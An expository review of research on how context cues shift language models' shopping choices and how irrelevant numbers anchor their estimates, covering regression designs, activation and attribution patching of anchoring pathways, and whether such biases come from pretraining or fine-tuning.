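The right choice between two jars of jam depends on how much the buyer cares about quality and money, so researchers have no correct answer to use as a benchmark, as they did when checking Gemma's confidence on questions about latitude. A model's choices can still show a systematic error if they change with details that shouldn't matter. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), which reports consumer-choice experiments, warns that the choices of AI agents are "easily bent by superficial cues". One theory says such cues affect people by changing what they pay attention to. In September 2026, Sun and colleagues tested whether the cues affect language models in the same way.

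### One choice, two explanations

*A Cognitive Theory of Reasoning and Choice* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a buyer first works out what kind of problem they face by comparing the situation with past ones. Jam in a plain jar on a supermarket shelf reminds the buyer of buying staples, while the same jam in a fancy jar on a wooden tasting board reminds them of enjoying a treat at home. Kinds of problem that the buyer has met often also come to mind more easily. This classification then directs the buyer's attention towards price if the purchase seems a necessity and towards quality if it seems a pleasure.

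The theory gives each jar a value:

value = α_Q × q − α_P × p

Here q is quality, p is price, and α_Q and α_P are the weights the buyer puts on them. "Attention" means these weights, not a network's attention mechanism.

Suppose the standard jam has a quality of 4 and costs $3, and the fancy jam has a quality of 7 and costs $7. The fancy jam is 3 points better and costs $4 more. A buyer who sees jam as a necessity might weight quality at α_Q = 0.5 and price at α_P = 1. The fancy jam's advantage is then 0.5 × 3 − 1 × 4 = −2.5, so the buyer takes the standard one. If the tasting board changes the weights to α_Q = 1 and α_P = 0.5, the advantage becomes 1 × 3 − 0.5 × 4 = +1, and the buyer takes the fancy one.

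But the tasting board might instead leave the weights at 0.5 and 1 and add a fixed liking for the premium product, worth 3.5. The advantage is again −2.5 + 3.5 = +1. The two explanations come apart only when the price or quality changes:

| Change to the fancy jam | Its advantage, plain setting | Tasting board changes the weights | Tasting board adds a fixed liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.5 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
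| Price rises by $1 | −3.5 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Quality rises by 1 point | −2.0 | +2.0 | +1.5 |

In the plain setting, raising the fancy jam's price by a dollar lowers its score by one point. The drop is still one point if the context adds a fixed liking for the jam, but only half a point if the context changes the weights.

Choice rates can also mislead in practice about how large a price difference a cue can offset. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) had GPT-4o choose between matched headphones that differed in a sentence from the seller. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the pair marked "Only a few left in stock" over the pair without that sentence 95 per cent of the time, but raising the marked pair's price by 1.6 per cent cut that to 50 per cent. It chose headphones marked "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" over those marked "1 out of 10 buyers returns it" only 72 per cent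 of the time, but continued to favour them until they cost 22 per cent more.

The estimates also suggest that some cues change how much price matters. As the price rose, GPT-4o's preference fell about a quarter as fast when the product was labelled a best-seller "chosen by over 10,000 customers" as it did without a cue. But this estimate pools six pairs of headphones, and the price increase needed to cancel the best-seller cue ranged from 10 to more than 26 per cent across the pairs. If GPT-4o stopped choosing each product abruptly, but at a different price for each, the pooled curve would fall gradually even if the cue had not changed GPT-4o's sensitivity to price.

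### Five cues and 140,000 questions

Sun and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each pair of products with itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described five versions of each of 100 products, from budget to luxury, in descriptions of similar length with no brand names. GPT 5.4 rated the quality of each description from 0 to 100 without seeing the price. The tested language models then chose between neighbouring versions, presented in both orders, for a total of 800 questions.

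Each question appeared once without a cue and once with each version of five cues:

| Cue | Pleasure version | Practical version |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for shopping | Curiosity, or a possible upgrade | Replacing a worn-out product |
| Shop | Specialist page with staff picks | Comparison page sorted by price |
| Payment | Gift card | Ordinary bank account |
| Justification | A treat after a demanding project | An ordinary purchase |
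| Focus | How the product would improve the experience | How to complete the purchase, and its tradeoffs |

That gave 8,800 questions. The researchers repeated them with ten prices for the better product, up to double the original, and separately with five descriptions of its quality, bringing the total to about 140,000.

Twelve language models took part. Ten of them provided logits, and for these ten the researchers fitted a regression:

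logit difference = β_H × H + β_R × log r + β_HR × H × log r + controls

H is 1 for a pleasure cue and 0 for a practical one. In the price questions, r is the factor by which the researchers multiplied the better product's price. In the quality questions, r is the ratio of the two quality ratings. β_R measures sensitivity to price or quality under practical cues, and β_HR measures how much a pleasure cue changes that sensitivity. For example, if β_R is −2 for price and β_HR is 0.5, the pleasure cue weakens the effect of price from −2 to −1.5.

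The theory predicts a positive β_HR in both sets of questions, because price should matter less and quality more. A fixed preference for the premium product would raise β_H and leave β_HR at zero.

### The choices moved as predicted, but the weights did not

All twelve language models chose the better product more often after pleasure cues than after practical ones, and on average more than twice as often. The justification cue had the largest effect and the payment cue the smallest. Most of the gap came from the practical cues. Without any cue, the models already leaned towards the better product, and their choices were 2.8 times closer to their choices under pleasure cues than under practical cues.

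The weights did not follow this pattern. Across the 50 combinations of ten language models and five cues, the pleasure cue made the model both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality in only 26 per cent of cases. Both sensitivities moved opposite to the prediction in 12 per cent, and only one moved as predicted in the remaining 62 per cent. If a coin toss decided the direction of each shift, the expected figures would be 25, 25 and 50 per cent. The shop cue produced both predicted shifts in six of the ten models, and the reason for shopping produced them in none.

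Careless answers don't explain this, because the estimates were precise and all ten models preferred lower prices and higher quality under both kinds of cue. Doubling the price ratio made the models choose the better product 15 percentage points less often on average, and doubling the quality ratio made them choose it 44 points more often.

Sun and colleagues conclude that language models make these decisions by a different mechanism from people. But the 62 per cent is weaker evidence for this than it looks. In those combinations, the pleasure cue made a model either more sensitive to both features or less sensitive to both, as would happen if the cue changed how decisive the model was.

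Suppose the tasting board changes the quality weight from 0.5 to 1 and the price weight from 1 to 0.5, as the theory predicts, but also makes the model less decisive, shrinking all its logit differences to 40 per cent of what they would otherwise be. The measured weights will be 0.4 for quality and 0.2 for price. Sensitivity to quality appears to have fallen from 0.5 to 0.4, so this combination counts as a partial failure. But the ratio of the quality weight to the price weight has risen from 0.5 to 2, so an extra point of quality now offsets a much larger difference in price.

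The paper describes a rise in this ratio as the theory's prediction, but it sorts the results by the two separate shifts. The ratio certainly rose in the 26 per cent and fell in the 12 per cent. Calculating it for the other combinations would show whether the theory fails in most cases or only in a minority.

The comparison with people is also indirect, because the researchers took their predictions from the theory and earlier human studies and did not ask people the same questions. Bordalo and colleagues cite work by Wakefield and Inman, who found that people care less about price when they see a product as a pleasure. But the study behind the justification cue, Okada's *Justification Effects on Consumer Choice of Hedonic and Utilitarian Goods* (2005), found that people will spend more time to get pleasurable goods and more money to get practical ones. Pleasure may therefore make some buyers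 more reluctant to spend money, unless they can justify it. People given these 140,000 questions might not show both predicted shifts either.

### Do language models classify purchases?

Even if the weights behave unpredictably, a language model might still classify the purchase, which is the theory's first step. Sun and colleagues tested this in three ways on seven Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models.

In one experiment, eight example questions came before a question with no cue. The examples were about other products and included no choices, so the models had no earlier answers to copy. The models chose the better product 49 per cent of the time when all eight examples had practical cues, and 74 per cent of the time when all eight had pleasure cues. The theory predicts this, since someone who has recently seen many pleasure purchases should be quicker to recognise another. But cheerful text may also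 influence later choices, as restaurant reviews did in Zheng's experiment with stocks and bonds. Measuring the price and quality weights after the examples would help distinguish the two explanations, because there is no reason to expect a change of tone alone to shift the weights in the predicted directions.

For the next test, GPT 5.4 rated each product from 0 (entirely practical) to 100 (entirely pleasurable), with dish soap near the bottom and greeting cards near the top. If a language model treats anything above 50 as a pleasure, and cues move the score by 20 points in either direction, then soap with a score of 5 stays practical and cards with a score of 95 stay pleasurable under either cue. But a product with a score of 45 becomes a pleasure at 65 under one cue and stays practical at 25 under the other. Cues should therefore matter most for products in the middle, and the results matched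 this prediction.

This result is based on changes in choice rates, which have little room to move near 0 or 100 per cent. A fixed liking worth 2 logits would raise a choice rate from 50 to 88 per cent, but only from 95 to 99 per cent. If the language models already chose fairly consistently for soap and greeting cards, a fixed liking could produce the same peak in the middle.

The last test is more convincing because it measured the effect in logits, which have no such ceiling. Cues moved the logits most on questions where a language model had no strong preference without a cue. A fixed liking would move them by the same amount on every question. Changed weights alone don't explain the pattern either, because their effect depends on how far apart the products are in price and quality, not on how undecided the buyer is. In the jam example, the change in weights adds 3.5 to the fancy jam's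 advantage, and it would add 7 if both gaps were twice as large.

Classification can explain this result if the models were undecided because they could not classify the purchase. But they may also have been undecided between two equally attractive bars of soap that they easily classified as practical. The researchers point out that Bayesian explanations and some explanations based on limited attention rely on similar reasoning about uncertainty, and they do not claim to have distinguished these from classification.

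A language model might classify the purchase and then apply a rule of thumb, such as taking the better product when the purchase is a treat, without reconsidering how much price and quality matter. This would fit all of the results above fairly well, and it would mean that the theory's first step is right for language models but its second is wrong.

### Would a more capable model ignore the cues?

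Economists often attribute context effects to limited mental capacity. A buyer who can't consider everything relies on whatever the situation brings to mind. If language models have the same limitation, larger models and models that reason for longer before answering should be less affected by cues.

Sun and colleagues found that neither using a larger model nor letting it reason reliably reduced the effect of the cues on choices. The two largest Qwen 3 models were less affected than the two smallest, but Gemma 3 27B was about three times as affected as Gemma 3 4B. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were more affected on average than Qwen 3 32B. Letting the Qwen models reason did not reduce the effect, and it increased the effect in two of the four.

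This is evidence against a simple capacity explanation but not against the theory of classification. Bordalo and colleagues expect context to matter even in simple problems where the buyer has all the information, because the buyer learned from experience which features to attend to. A buyer who remembered more treats and staples would therefore still pay attention to the tasting board.

Size is also an imperfect measure of capacity. A larger language model may be better at weighing price against quality, which should shrink the effect of the cue, but also better at detecting that the shopper mentioned a treat, which should enlarge it. The overall effect could therefore grow or shrink with size even if limited capacity were part of the cause. The researchers suggest that post-training may also counteract any gain in rationality.

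The results for reasoning have similar problems. The Qwen models could use up to 4,096 tokens, but that ceiling doesn't show how much they reasoned about a chef's knife. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) set ceilings of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens for several language models, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every setting. Kraishan counted the tokens each model used and still found no reliable fall in six biases as reasoning grew longer. That supports the conclusion about capacity, although the range of reasoning lengths was narrow for most models.

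Reasoning did have one clear effect on the weights. With the focus cue, which is almost an instruction on how to think about the purchase, all four Qwen models made both predicted shifts only when they reasoned. This is hard to interpret because the researchers read the logits after the reasoning had finished. By then the model may already have named the product it would choose, and the logits would mostly reflect that decision.

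The strongest evidence on the other side comes from choices between gambles. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested 20 language models and 360 people on choices such as one between a 70 per cent chance of $100 and another gamble. Reasoning models gave nearly the same answers regardless of the order of the options or whether the wording emphasised gains or losses, while both factors strongly affected conversational models. Comparisons between open models with and without training in mathematical reasoning suggest that this training makes the difference. Many conversational models chose less rationally when asked for a mathematical explanation than when asked for one sentence, so the difference does not come from writing more.

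Ge and colleagues used only three basic pairs of gambles, but their result is easy to reconcile with the shopping experiment. A language model can calculate a gamble's average payoff, and once it has, the wording no longer matters. There is no comparable calculation for choosing between two jars of jam, so more reasoning may just produce more reasons to follow the cue. Bini and colleagues found a similar division. The advanced language models that did well on questions about beliefs gave more human-like answers than simpler models to questions about preferences.

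A fairer test of capacity would therefore use shopping questions that have a correct answer. The prompt could show the quality ratings and state that each extra point is worth 50 cents to the shopper. If limited capacity causes the context effects, larger models and longer reasoning should reduce them on these questions.

### Doing what the shopper seems to want

The same change would help test another explanation, which Sun and colleagues raise but do not examine. The language models may be personalising their answers by inferring from the cue what the shopper wants. Each question ended with "Which option should I choose?", so the language model was advising someone else, and any hint about that person's preferences was relevant to its answer.

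The cues hinted at price and quality, although the researchers say they never mention either. In their example of a chef's knife, the practical shopper wants a replacement "without overpaying" and looks at a page "sorted by price", while the other shopper's page has "quality notes". A sensible human adviser would also recommend a cheaper knife to the first shopper, and nobody would call that a bias.

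The effect sizes give mixed support for personalisation. The payment cue had the smallest effect, and it also gives the least information about the shopper's wishes, since the shopper keeps any unspent money in both versions. But the focus cue had only a moderate effect, even though it comes close to stating what the shopper cares about.

Personalisation could explain why some of the most capable language models were the most affected by context. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), a benchmark for inferring users' unstated preferences from their past conversations, found that success depended more on reasoning than on handling long texts. If personalisation causes the context effects, they could therefore grow as models improve, whereas effects caused by a capacity limit should shrink.

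Personalisation does not easily explain why the weights often stayed the same, though. An adviser who infers that a shopper is worried about overpaying should become more sensitive to price. The theory of attention predicts the same shift, and the language models often failed to show it. Personalisation fits unchanged weights only if the language model guesses which product the shopper would like to hear recommended without considering the shopper's priorities.

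One way to test for personalisation is to state what a point of quality is worth to the shopper, which leaves the language model little to infer. If a gift card still made it recommend the more expensive knife, personalisation would be a poor explanation. Another way is to attribute the cue to someone else, for instance by mentioning that the previous customer was buying a treat. If the cue still changed the recommendation, personalisation would look less likely, but this test is less reliable because language models often confuse the two people. In *PersonaMem-v2*, they were right only 17.5 per cent of the time when they had to tell other people's preferences from the user's own.

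## Irrelevant numbers that pull estimates: what internal pathways and training histories show

An adviser who responds to a shopper's gift card isn't clearly making a mistake, because the card may be evidence of what the shopper wants, but a random number provides no such evidence. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman had people watch a wheel stop on a number and then estimate what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median estimate was 25 per cent after the wheel stopped on 10 and 45 per cent after it stopped on 65. Psychologists call this anchoring, where a person's estimate moves towards a number (the anchor) they have just seen.

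A common measure of its strength is the anchoring index:

index = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

The index is 0 if the anchor makes no difference and 1 if people repeat it. In the wheel experiment it was 20 ÷ 55, or about 0.36. Gabaix's formula for limited attention gives the same result if the default is the anchor and m is 0.64. Limited attention therefore describes anchoring well, but it doesn't explain how the anchor influences the estimate.

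### Three ways a number could get in

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) reviews several explanations that psychologists have proposed. One is that people start from the number, adjust towards a plausible answer and stop too soon. Another is that people recall facts that agree with the number. For example, someone who considers whether the share might be 65 per cent will think of the many African countries they can name, and those countries then influence the estimate. The simplest explanation is that the number is still active in memory, so it and similar numbers come to mind more easily, whatever the question.

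Huang and colleagues cite findings that incentives and warnings don't reliably reduce anchoring in people, which is a problem for the idea that anchoring comes from adjusting too little from the initial number. There are also doubts about whether a number has any effect merely by being present. A discussion on the forum LessWrong, *is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, mentions a 2008 experiment on numbers in people's surroundings, but a much larger replication found no effect.

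Suppose a user tells a language model that a slot machine stopped on 49, then asks how many days the Moon takes to orbit the Earth (about 27). The explanations predict different processes inside the model, but none of them applies exactly to language models.

| Explanation | Prediction for a language model | Where the comparison is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting too little | Early layers or reasoning steps favour 49, and later ones move towards 27 without reaching it | A network always runs all its layers, so it can't stop early to save effort |
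| Recalling agreeing facts | The number changes what the network retrieves about the Moon | A network may not retrieve separate facts, so it is unclear what counts as an agreeing one |
| Number active in memory | The number raises the logits of 49 and similar numbers, and information about the Moon stays the same | The whole prompt stays available, so something else must determine which numbers have an effect |

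In a language model, the explanation that the irrelevant number is still active is hard to distinguish from copying. Adjustment fits written reasoning better than the layers of a network, because a model can write down a first estimate, revise it, and stop at any point.

### When the number could be a hint

Huang and colleagues tested 11 language models on 100 questions. In 60 of them, the model first had to compare the answer with an anchor number, for example by saying whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords. The other 40 questions each followed an unrelated statement such as "The slot machine stopped on 114." Between 22 and 61 per cent of the questions met the researchers' criteria for anchoring, depending on the model.

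The comparison questions met the criteria more often in eight of the eleven language models. For GPT-4o, the rates were 37 per cent with a comparison and 13 per cent with an unrelated statement. This favours the explanation that an anchor brings to mind facts that agree with it, because a comparison makes the model consider the anchor as a possible answer. But the model may also take the comparison as a hint about the size of the answer, since people seldom ask whether a country has more than 2,500 fjords when it has only a dozen.

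The two rates also come from different measures. For unrelated statements, Huang and colleagues counted an effect as anchoring only if the average answer changed significantly and the answers with and without the statement differed by a large amount on average. They ignored the direction of each difference, so random variation made the effect look larger, and a shift away from the number could count as anchoring.

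Sometimes the number is almost an instruction. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) gave six language models passages with grammatical errors and told them exactly how many errors to find. The stated number was either two too high or two too low. Switching between the two changed the number of errors that the GPT and Claude models reported by 3.3 to 3.7 on average, but changed the Gemini models' reports by only about 0.1 to 0.2. In one case, GPT-4o was told that a passage with four errors had six, and it reported one real error and five unsupported ones. Yang acknowledges that the experiment can't separate anchoring from imitation or from following instructions.

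A better test keeps the number the same and changes its apparent relevance. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, presented the same numbers either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as figures from a reliable source. These anchors were 1.5 times the true value and the true value divided by 1.5. If a number pulls estimates just by being active, the description of its source should make no difference.

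With random numbers as anchors, the average index was small for GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For Qwen3-8B it was about 0.95 on a logarithmic version of the index, which means its estimates were typically 2.15 times as large after the high anchor as after the low one. Copying the anchors outright would have made them 2.25 times as large. Asking for five weighted estimates reduced Qwen's index to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20.

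Newer language models may still be susceptible to anchors when they are unsure of the answer. In preliminary tests, GPT-6.1 Sol answered so many questions correctly that Jhang dropped the anchoring hypotheses from the main analysis. A model that already has the answer is unlikely to use an anchor, whatever its source.

### Patching one pair of prompts

In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) traced the effect of an irrelevant number inside four networks, the base and post-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions, each with nine options that included the correct answer, a low anchor and a high anchor. In the Moon question, for example, the correct answer was 27 days and the anchors were 15 and 49.

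Each anchored prompt began with a sentence about a slot machine that stopped on the anchor. A matching control prompt had a string of Xs in place of the number, with the same number of tokens. The options were the same in both prompts. Owusu and colleagues then measured how far the correct option was ahead of the anchor option:

lead = logit of correct option − logit of anchor option

Suppose the lead is 4 with the Xs and 1 with the number 49. The number has cost the correct answer 3 logits. Activation patching tests whether a particular part of the network carries this effect:

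1. Run the control prompt and record the activity of every component.
2. Run the anchored prompt and record the lead.
3. Run the anchored prompt again, but replace one component's activity with its activity from the control run.
4. Measure the new lead. If it rises from 1 to 2.5, the replacement has restored half of the lost 3 logits.

This requires a separate run for each component or pathway, and a network has far too many pathways to test them all this way. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all of them from only a few runs:

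estimated effect = change in activity × slope

The slope is the rate at which the lead changes when the activity increases slightly. A standard calculation finds the slopes for the whole network at once. If a component's activity is 5 in the anchored run and 2 in the control run, and the slope is −0.4, replacing the anchored value with the control value should change the lead by (2 − 5) × −0.4 = +1.2.

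The estimate can be wrong if the slope isn't constant. Suppose the slope is 0 when the activity is 5 and changes steadily to −0.8 when the activity is 2. Using only the slope at 5 gives an estimated effect of 0, but the average slope is −0.4, so the real effect is −3 × −0.4 = 1.2. A refinement called integrated gradients reduces this error by averaging the slopes at several points between the two prompts.

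Owusu and colleagues used these estimates only to rank the components and pathways. They then tested the rankings with real patching. They kept the top-ranked parts at their control values, gave everything else its anchored values, and calculated

share recovered = (lead after patching − anchored lead) ÷ (control lead − anchored lead)

In the example, a lead of 3.4 after patching would mean that the chosen parts had recovered (3.4 − 1) ÷ 3, or 80 per cent, of the difference.

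### Pathways do better than single components

The irrelevant number, or anchor, moved all four language models' average answers in the expected direction. In the base version of Qwen, the low anchor lowered the average by 11 per cent of the range between the options, and the high anchor raised it by 13 per cent. With options from 15 to 49 days, these shifts would be 3.8 and 4.6 days. In the base version of Llama, the average moved by only about 4 per cent in each direction.

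The researchers then varied how much of the network they kept, from 0.1 per cent to all of it, and combined the results into a score with a maximum of 1. These are the scores for the base version of Qwen with high anchors:

| Method of estimating effects | Single components | Pathways between components |
|---|---|---|
| One slope | 0.490 | 0.923 |
| Average of several slopes | 0.657 | 0.965 |

The difference between 0.490 and 0.965 overstates the advantage of pathways because it also includes the benefit of averaging the slopes. Pathways led by 0.923 to 0.490 without averaging and by 0.965 to 0.657 with it. They also did better in every such comparison for the other three networks and for low anchors.

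A score of 0.490 is also worse than it looks, since most randomly chosen sets of pathways scored about 0.25. The score includes the area under a straight line from the result for half the network to the result for the whole network. A selection that recovers nothing at half the network still gets 0.25 from the triangle under that line.

The result suggests that the effect travels along particular connections, and that looking for a few "biased" components would be misleading. But selecting pathways is also more precise than selecting components, because keeping a component keeps all its connections to other components, whether or not they matter for anchoring. Owusu and colleagues note that earlier research also found pathways more faithful, so the advantage of pathways isn't specific to anchoring.

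### Shared pathways and what they share

Low and high anchors acted through much the same pathways. About two-thirds of the top 5 per cent of pathways for one were also in the top 5 per cent for the other, whereas two unrelated selections of that size would share about 5 per cent. Pathways found with one kind of anchor also recovered the effect of the other, with scores between 0.93 and 0.98. Owusu and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of a shared pathway for anchoring.

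However, the design makes some overlap between the pathways likely. Both comparisons are between a prompt containing a number and one containing a string of Xs, so a pathway that only detects numbers would appear in both. The anchor is also one of the answer options, so a pathway that finds the option matching the slot machine's number would help produce the effect for both low and high anchors. Researchers could test this by comparing the low-anchor prompt directly with the high-anchor prompt and removing both anchors from the options. Any pathways that still mattered would have to carry information about the number's size.

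In one preliminary test, the post-trained version of Qwen moved away from the number when the question had only two options. The low anchor raised its average answer by 11 per cent of the range, and the high anchor lowered it by 42 per cent. This counts against the simplest form of copying, because a number that is merely active in memory should make a matching option more attractive in a short list too. The model may have recognised the slot machine's number as a distraction and avoided it, but it is unclear why it would do so less often with nine options.

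The types of component in the selected pathways are weak evidence for recall. Besides attention heads, a transformer contains feed-forward blocks, which process one position at a time. Earlier research has linked these blocks to stored facts. In the base version of Qwen, connections to or from them made up less than 5 per cent of all pathways but about 31 per cent of the selected ones. Owusu and colleagues point out that this doesn't show what the blocks do. The blocks may retrieve information about the Moon or just help to process the number 49.

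Post-training changed the most important pathways somewhat. The base and post-trained versions of each network shared about 65 per cent of their top pathways, slightly less than the overlap between low and high anchors within one network. But pathways from one version didn't always recover the anchor's effect in the other, especially with low anchors when only 5 per cent of the pathways were kept. In the base version of Qwen, its own pathways recovered 92 per cent of the effect of low anchors, while those from the post-trained version recovered 29 per cent. With high anchors, the pathways from the post-trained version recovered slightly more than the whole effect.

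These figures for small selections of pathways are rough. In the post-trained version of Llama, the pathways chosen for low anchors recovered 41 per cent of the low-anchor effect, but those chosen for high anchors recovered 81 per cent of it. If the pathways had been ranked perfectly, the ones chosen for high anchors would not have done so much better on the low-anchor effect than the ones chosen for low anchors. Some of the apparent change after post-training may therefore come from errors in the rankings.

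The lead is also an imperfect measure of anchoring. For the post-trained version of Llama with high anchors, the loss of lead correlated only weakly (0.18) with the shift in the average answer. The pathways the researchers found in that case affect one option's lead over the other, but they may not be the ones that move the whole estimate.

### Earlier studies of the network and the prompt

Huang and colleagues applied a form of activation patching to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using ten questions that had produced anchoring. They ran each question normally, then again after adding noise to the anchor, to words such as "higher" and "lower", and to the subject of the question. In further runs, they restored the original activity at one token and one layer at a time. They measured how much closer this brought the next-token probabilities to those in the normal run.

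Restoring the anchor and the comparison words helped only in the first half of the network, and generally less than restoring the subject of the question. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is "shallow" and happens mainly at an early stage. But restoring the number at its original position may have little effect in later layers because other positions in the text have already taken it in. In that case, the number could still affect the estimate much later.

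Their measure also shows only which tokens help restore the language model's usual answer, so it doesn't isolate anchoring. The number could matter for reasons unrelated to the bias, for example because the model needs it to answer the comparison question. Owusu and colleagues measured the pull towards the anchor more directly. They found the relevant pathways mostly in the earlier layers of Llama but in the middle and later layers of Qwen, so "shallow" doesn't describe both models.

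The language model's own answer of "higher" or "lower" had almost no influence on its later estimate. If the model were adjusting from the anchor, this answer should have been useful, because it gives the direction to adjust. However, the model could have computed the direction again when it made the estimate.

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, studied the prompt instead of the network. He divided prompts about the United Nations into four parts: the opening scene, the comparison question, the request for an estimate and the anchor. He tested six small, older language models with every combination of these parts. For each possible answer from 0 to 100 per cent, he calculated how much adding the anchor changed the answer's log probability, averaged over all combinations of the other parts.

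Raising the anchor from 10 to 65 usually raised the estimates, typically by about 7 percentage points, compared with 20 in the original experiment with people. But the anchor's calculated contribution didn't always rise with them. In GPT-Neo-125M, the estimates usually went up while the contribution went down.

The two results don't conflict, because Valencia-Clavijo averaged the contribution over all 101 answers. If a high anchor makes large percentages more likely and small ones less likely by the same amount, the average contribution doesn't change, even though the estimate rises. The average mainly measures whether the anchor makes the language model more likely to answer with a percentage at all. Comparing the contributions to large percentages with those to small ones would be more informative. Valencia-Clavijo does not claim to identify an internal mechanism.

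### Confidence matters more than accuracy

Owusu and colleagues also cite an earlier study by Owusu and Feldman, which found that a language model's resistance to anchors depends on its confidence. Confident models could resist an anchor even when they were wrong, and models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate, so a lack of knowledge alone does not explain anchoring.

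This finding fits all three explanations. A judge who adjusts from the anchor will stop sooner if a wide range of answers seems plausible. Facts that agree with the anchor will have more influence on a judge who has few other facts. An active number also has less effect when the model is confident because, as with the shopping cues, the same change in logits matters less when one answer is far ahead.

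The effect of reasoning is similarly ambiguous. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, the two reasoning models that Huang and colleagues tested, had the lowest rates of anchoring, at 25 and 22 per cent. Reasoning may have allowed more adjustment, but it could also have led the models to retrieve other facts or made them more certain of the correct answer. When the researchers told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to rethink its answer, anchoring rose from 40 to 48 per cent of questions, which is hard to explain if the only problem was that the model stopped adjusting too soon.

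### From a location to a process

Patching a connection would restore the correct answer whether that connection delivers a starting point for adjustment, information that changes what the network retrieves about the Moon, or a direct boost to the number 49. Knowing which pathways carry the effect is therefore not enough to determine how they produce it.

Asking how many times the Moon orbits the Earth in a year would help to tell these explanations apart, because a longer orbit means fewer orbits per year. The Moon completes about 13, but would complete only about 7 if each orbit took 49 days. A language model that has retrieved facts suggesting a long orbit should therefore give a smaller number, while one whose estimate is pulled toward 49 should give a larger one.

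Researchers could run the original prompt, which contains the number 49, and record the model's activity at the words "the Moon". They could then insert that activity while the model processes a new prompt with no anchor, which asks how many orbits the Moon makes per year. A lower answer would be good evidence that the anchor had changed the retrieved information. A higher answer would suggest that the inserted activity contained a trace of the number itself. If the answer stayed the same, the anchor probably affects the original estimate in some other way.

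Replacing the network's provisional estimate could help distinguish the two remaining explanations. Researchers could train a probe on prompts without anchors to read the network's current estimate at each layer. Partway through an anchored run, they could replace this estimate with the one from the control run, while leaving the number 49 available to later layers. If the network adjusts from a starting point, the anchoring should disappear, because the adjustment would continue from the control run's estimate. If the number keeps pulling on the estimate, some of the anchoring should return.

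| Intervention | Adjusting too little | Recalling agreeing facts | Number active in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move activity at "the Moon" to a prompt about orbits per year | No change | Answer falls from 13 towards 7 | No change, or a rise |
| Replace the provisional estimate partway through | Anchoring disappears | Anchoring may return if later layers use the altered facts | Some anchoring returns |

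The replacement would have to be repeated at several layers, because the number may have its whole effect before or after any one of them. The test also depends on the network having a provisional estimate. If the probe can't find one until the last few layers, adjustment within the network is an unlikely explanation, although adjustment in written reasoning would still be possible.

A simpler test, which needs no access to the network's internals, is to put the sentence about the slot machine after the question. In Qwen and Llama, each position in the text can use only information from earlier positions, so the sentence then can't alter the activity at "the Moon". If anchoring remains just as strong, it doesn't require that change. The model could still retrieve facts about the Moon later, when it forms its answer, so this test would narrow down the recall explanation without ruling it out.

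### Tracing biases back through training

The base models that Owusu and colleagues tested were already susceptible to anchors, so pretraining alone can produce anchoring. Post-training strengthened the effect of both low and high anchors in Qwen, but in Llama it strengthened the effect of low anchors and weakened that of high ones.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, investigated the origin of 32 biases, including anchoring. They used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and the datasets of instructions and answers that developers had used to fine-tune them. One dataset, Tulu-2, consists mainly of conversations, and the other, Flan, covers more than 1,000 language tasks. They fine-tuned each model on each dataset three times, using different random seeds, which determine such things as the order of the training examples. This produced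 12 fine-tuned versions.

The test for each bias compared answers to a neutral question with answers to a version designed to trigger the bias. In the anchoring test, the neutral question asked what level of resources to allocate, while the other version first asked whether the language model intended to allocate more than 74 per cent. Scores ranged from −1 to 1, and a positive score meant that answers shifted in the expected direction.

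Bias scores varied slightly more between random seeds than scores on a test of general knowledge did, and for some biases the score was near zero with one seed and much higher with another. Results from a single fine-tuned model are therefore weak evidence that a particular instruction dataset causes a bias.

Averaging over the three seeds gave more stable results, but the averages correlated with the scores of the developers' own fine-tuned versions at only 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. Itzhak and colleagues say that the averages largely preserve the original patterns. This somewhat overstates the match, because the correlations account for only about 24 and 35 per cent of the variation. Some of the mismatch may come from their using a training method that needs less compute and only 350,000 of Flan's 15 million examples.

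They then checked whether versions with the same base model had more similar biases than versions with the same instruction data. They used the silhouette score, which is close to 1 when groups are clearly separate and close to 0 when they overlap. Grouping the versions by base model gave 0.104, grouping by instruction data gave 0.028, and random grouping gave 0.014. Versions with different base models were about 12 per cent further apart on average than versions with the same one, compared with about 4 per cent for instruction data.

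The base model therefore mattered more, but 0.104 is still a low score, and the groups overlapped considerably. In a more detailed comparison based on individual scenarios, grouping by instruction data also did significantly better than chance, so it would be wrong to conclude that fine-tuning has no effect on biases.

### What "pretraining" includes

OLMo and T5 differ in network design and size as well as training text, so the experiment shows that something about the base model matters, but not that it is the text. Itzhak and colleagues acknowledge the difference in design. They found the same pattern in publicly available versions of Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which are more alike but still differ in more than their training text. Training the same network on two different bodies of text would separate the effect of the text from that of the design, but the researchers considered this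 too expensive.

The base models also showed few of the biases openly. One test measured the certainty effect, a stronger preference for sure outcomes over gambles than their value justifies. OLMo scored 0.00 before fine-tuning and −0.13 after, while T5 went from 0.09 to 0.17. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data, most versions kept the direction associated with their base model. They conclude that pretraining creates a hidden tendency that fine-tuning brings out.

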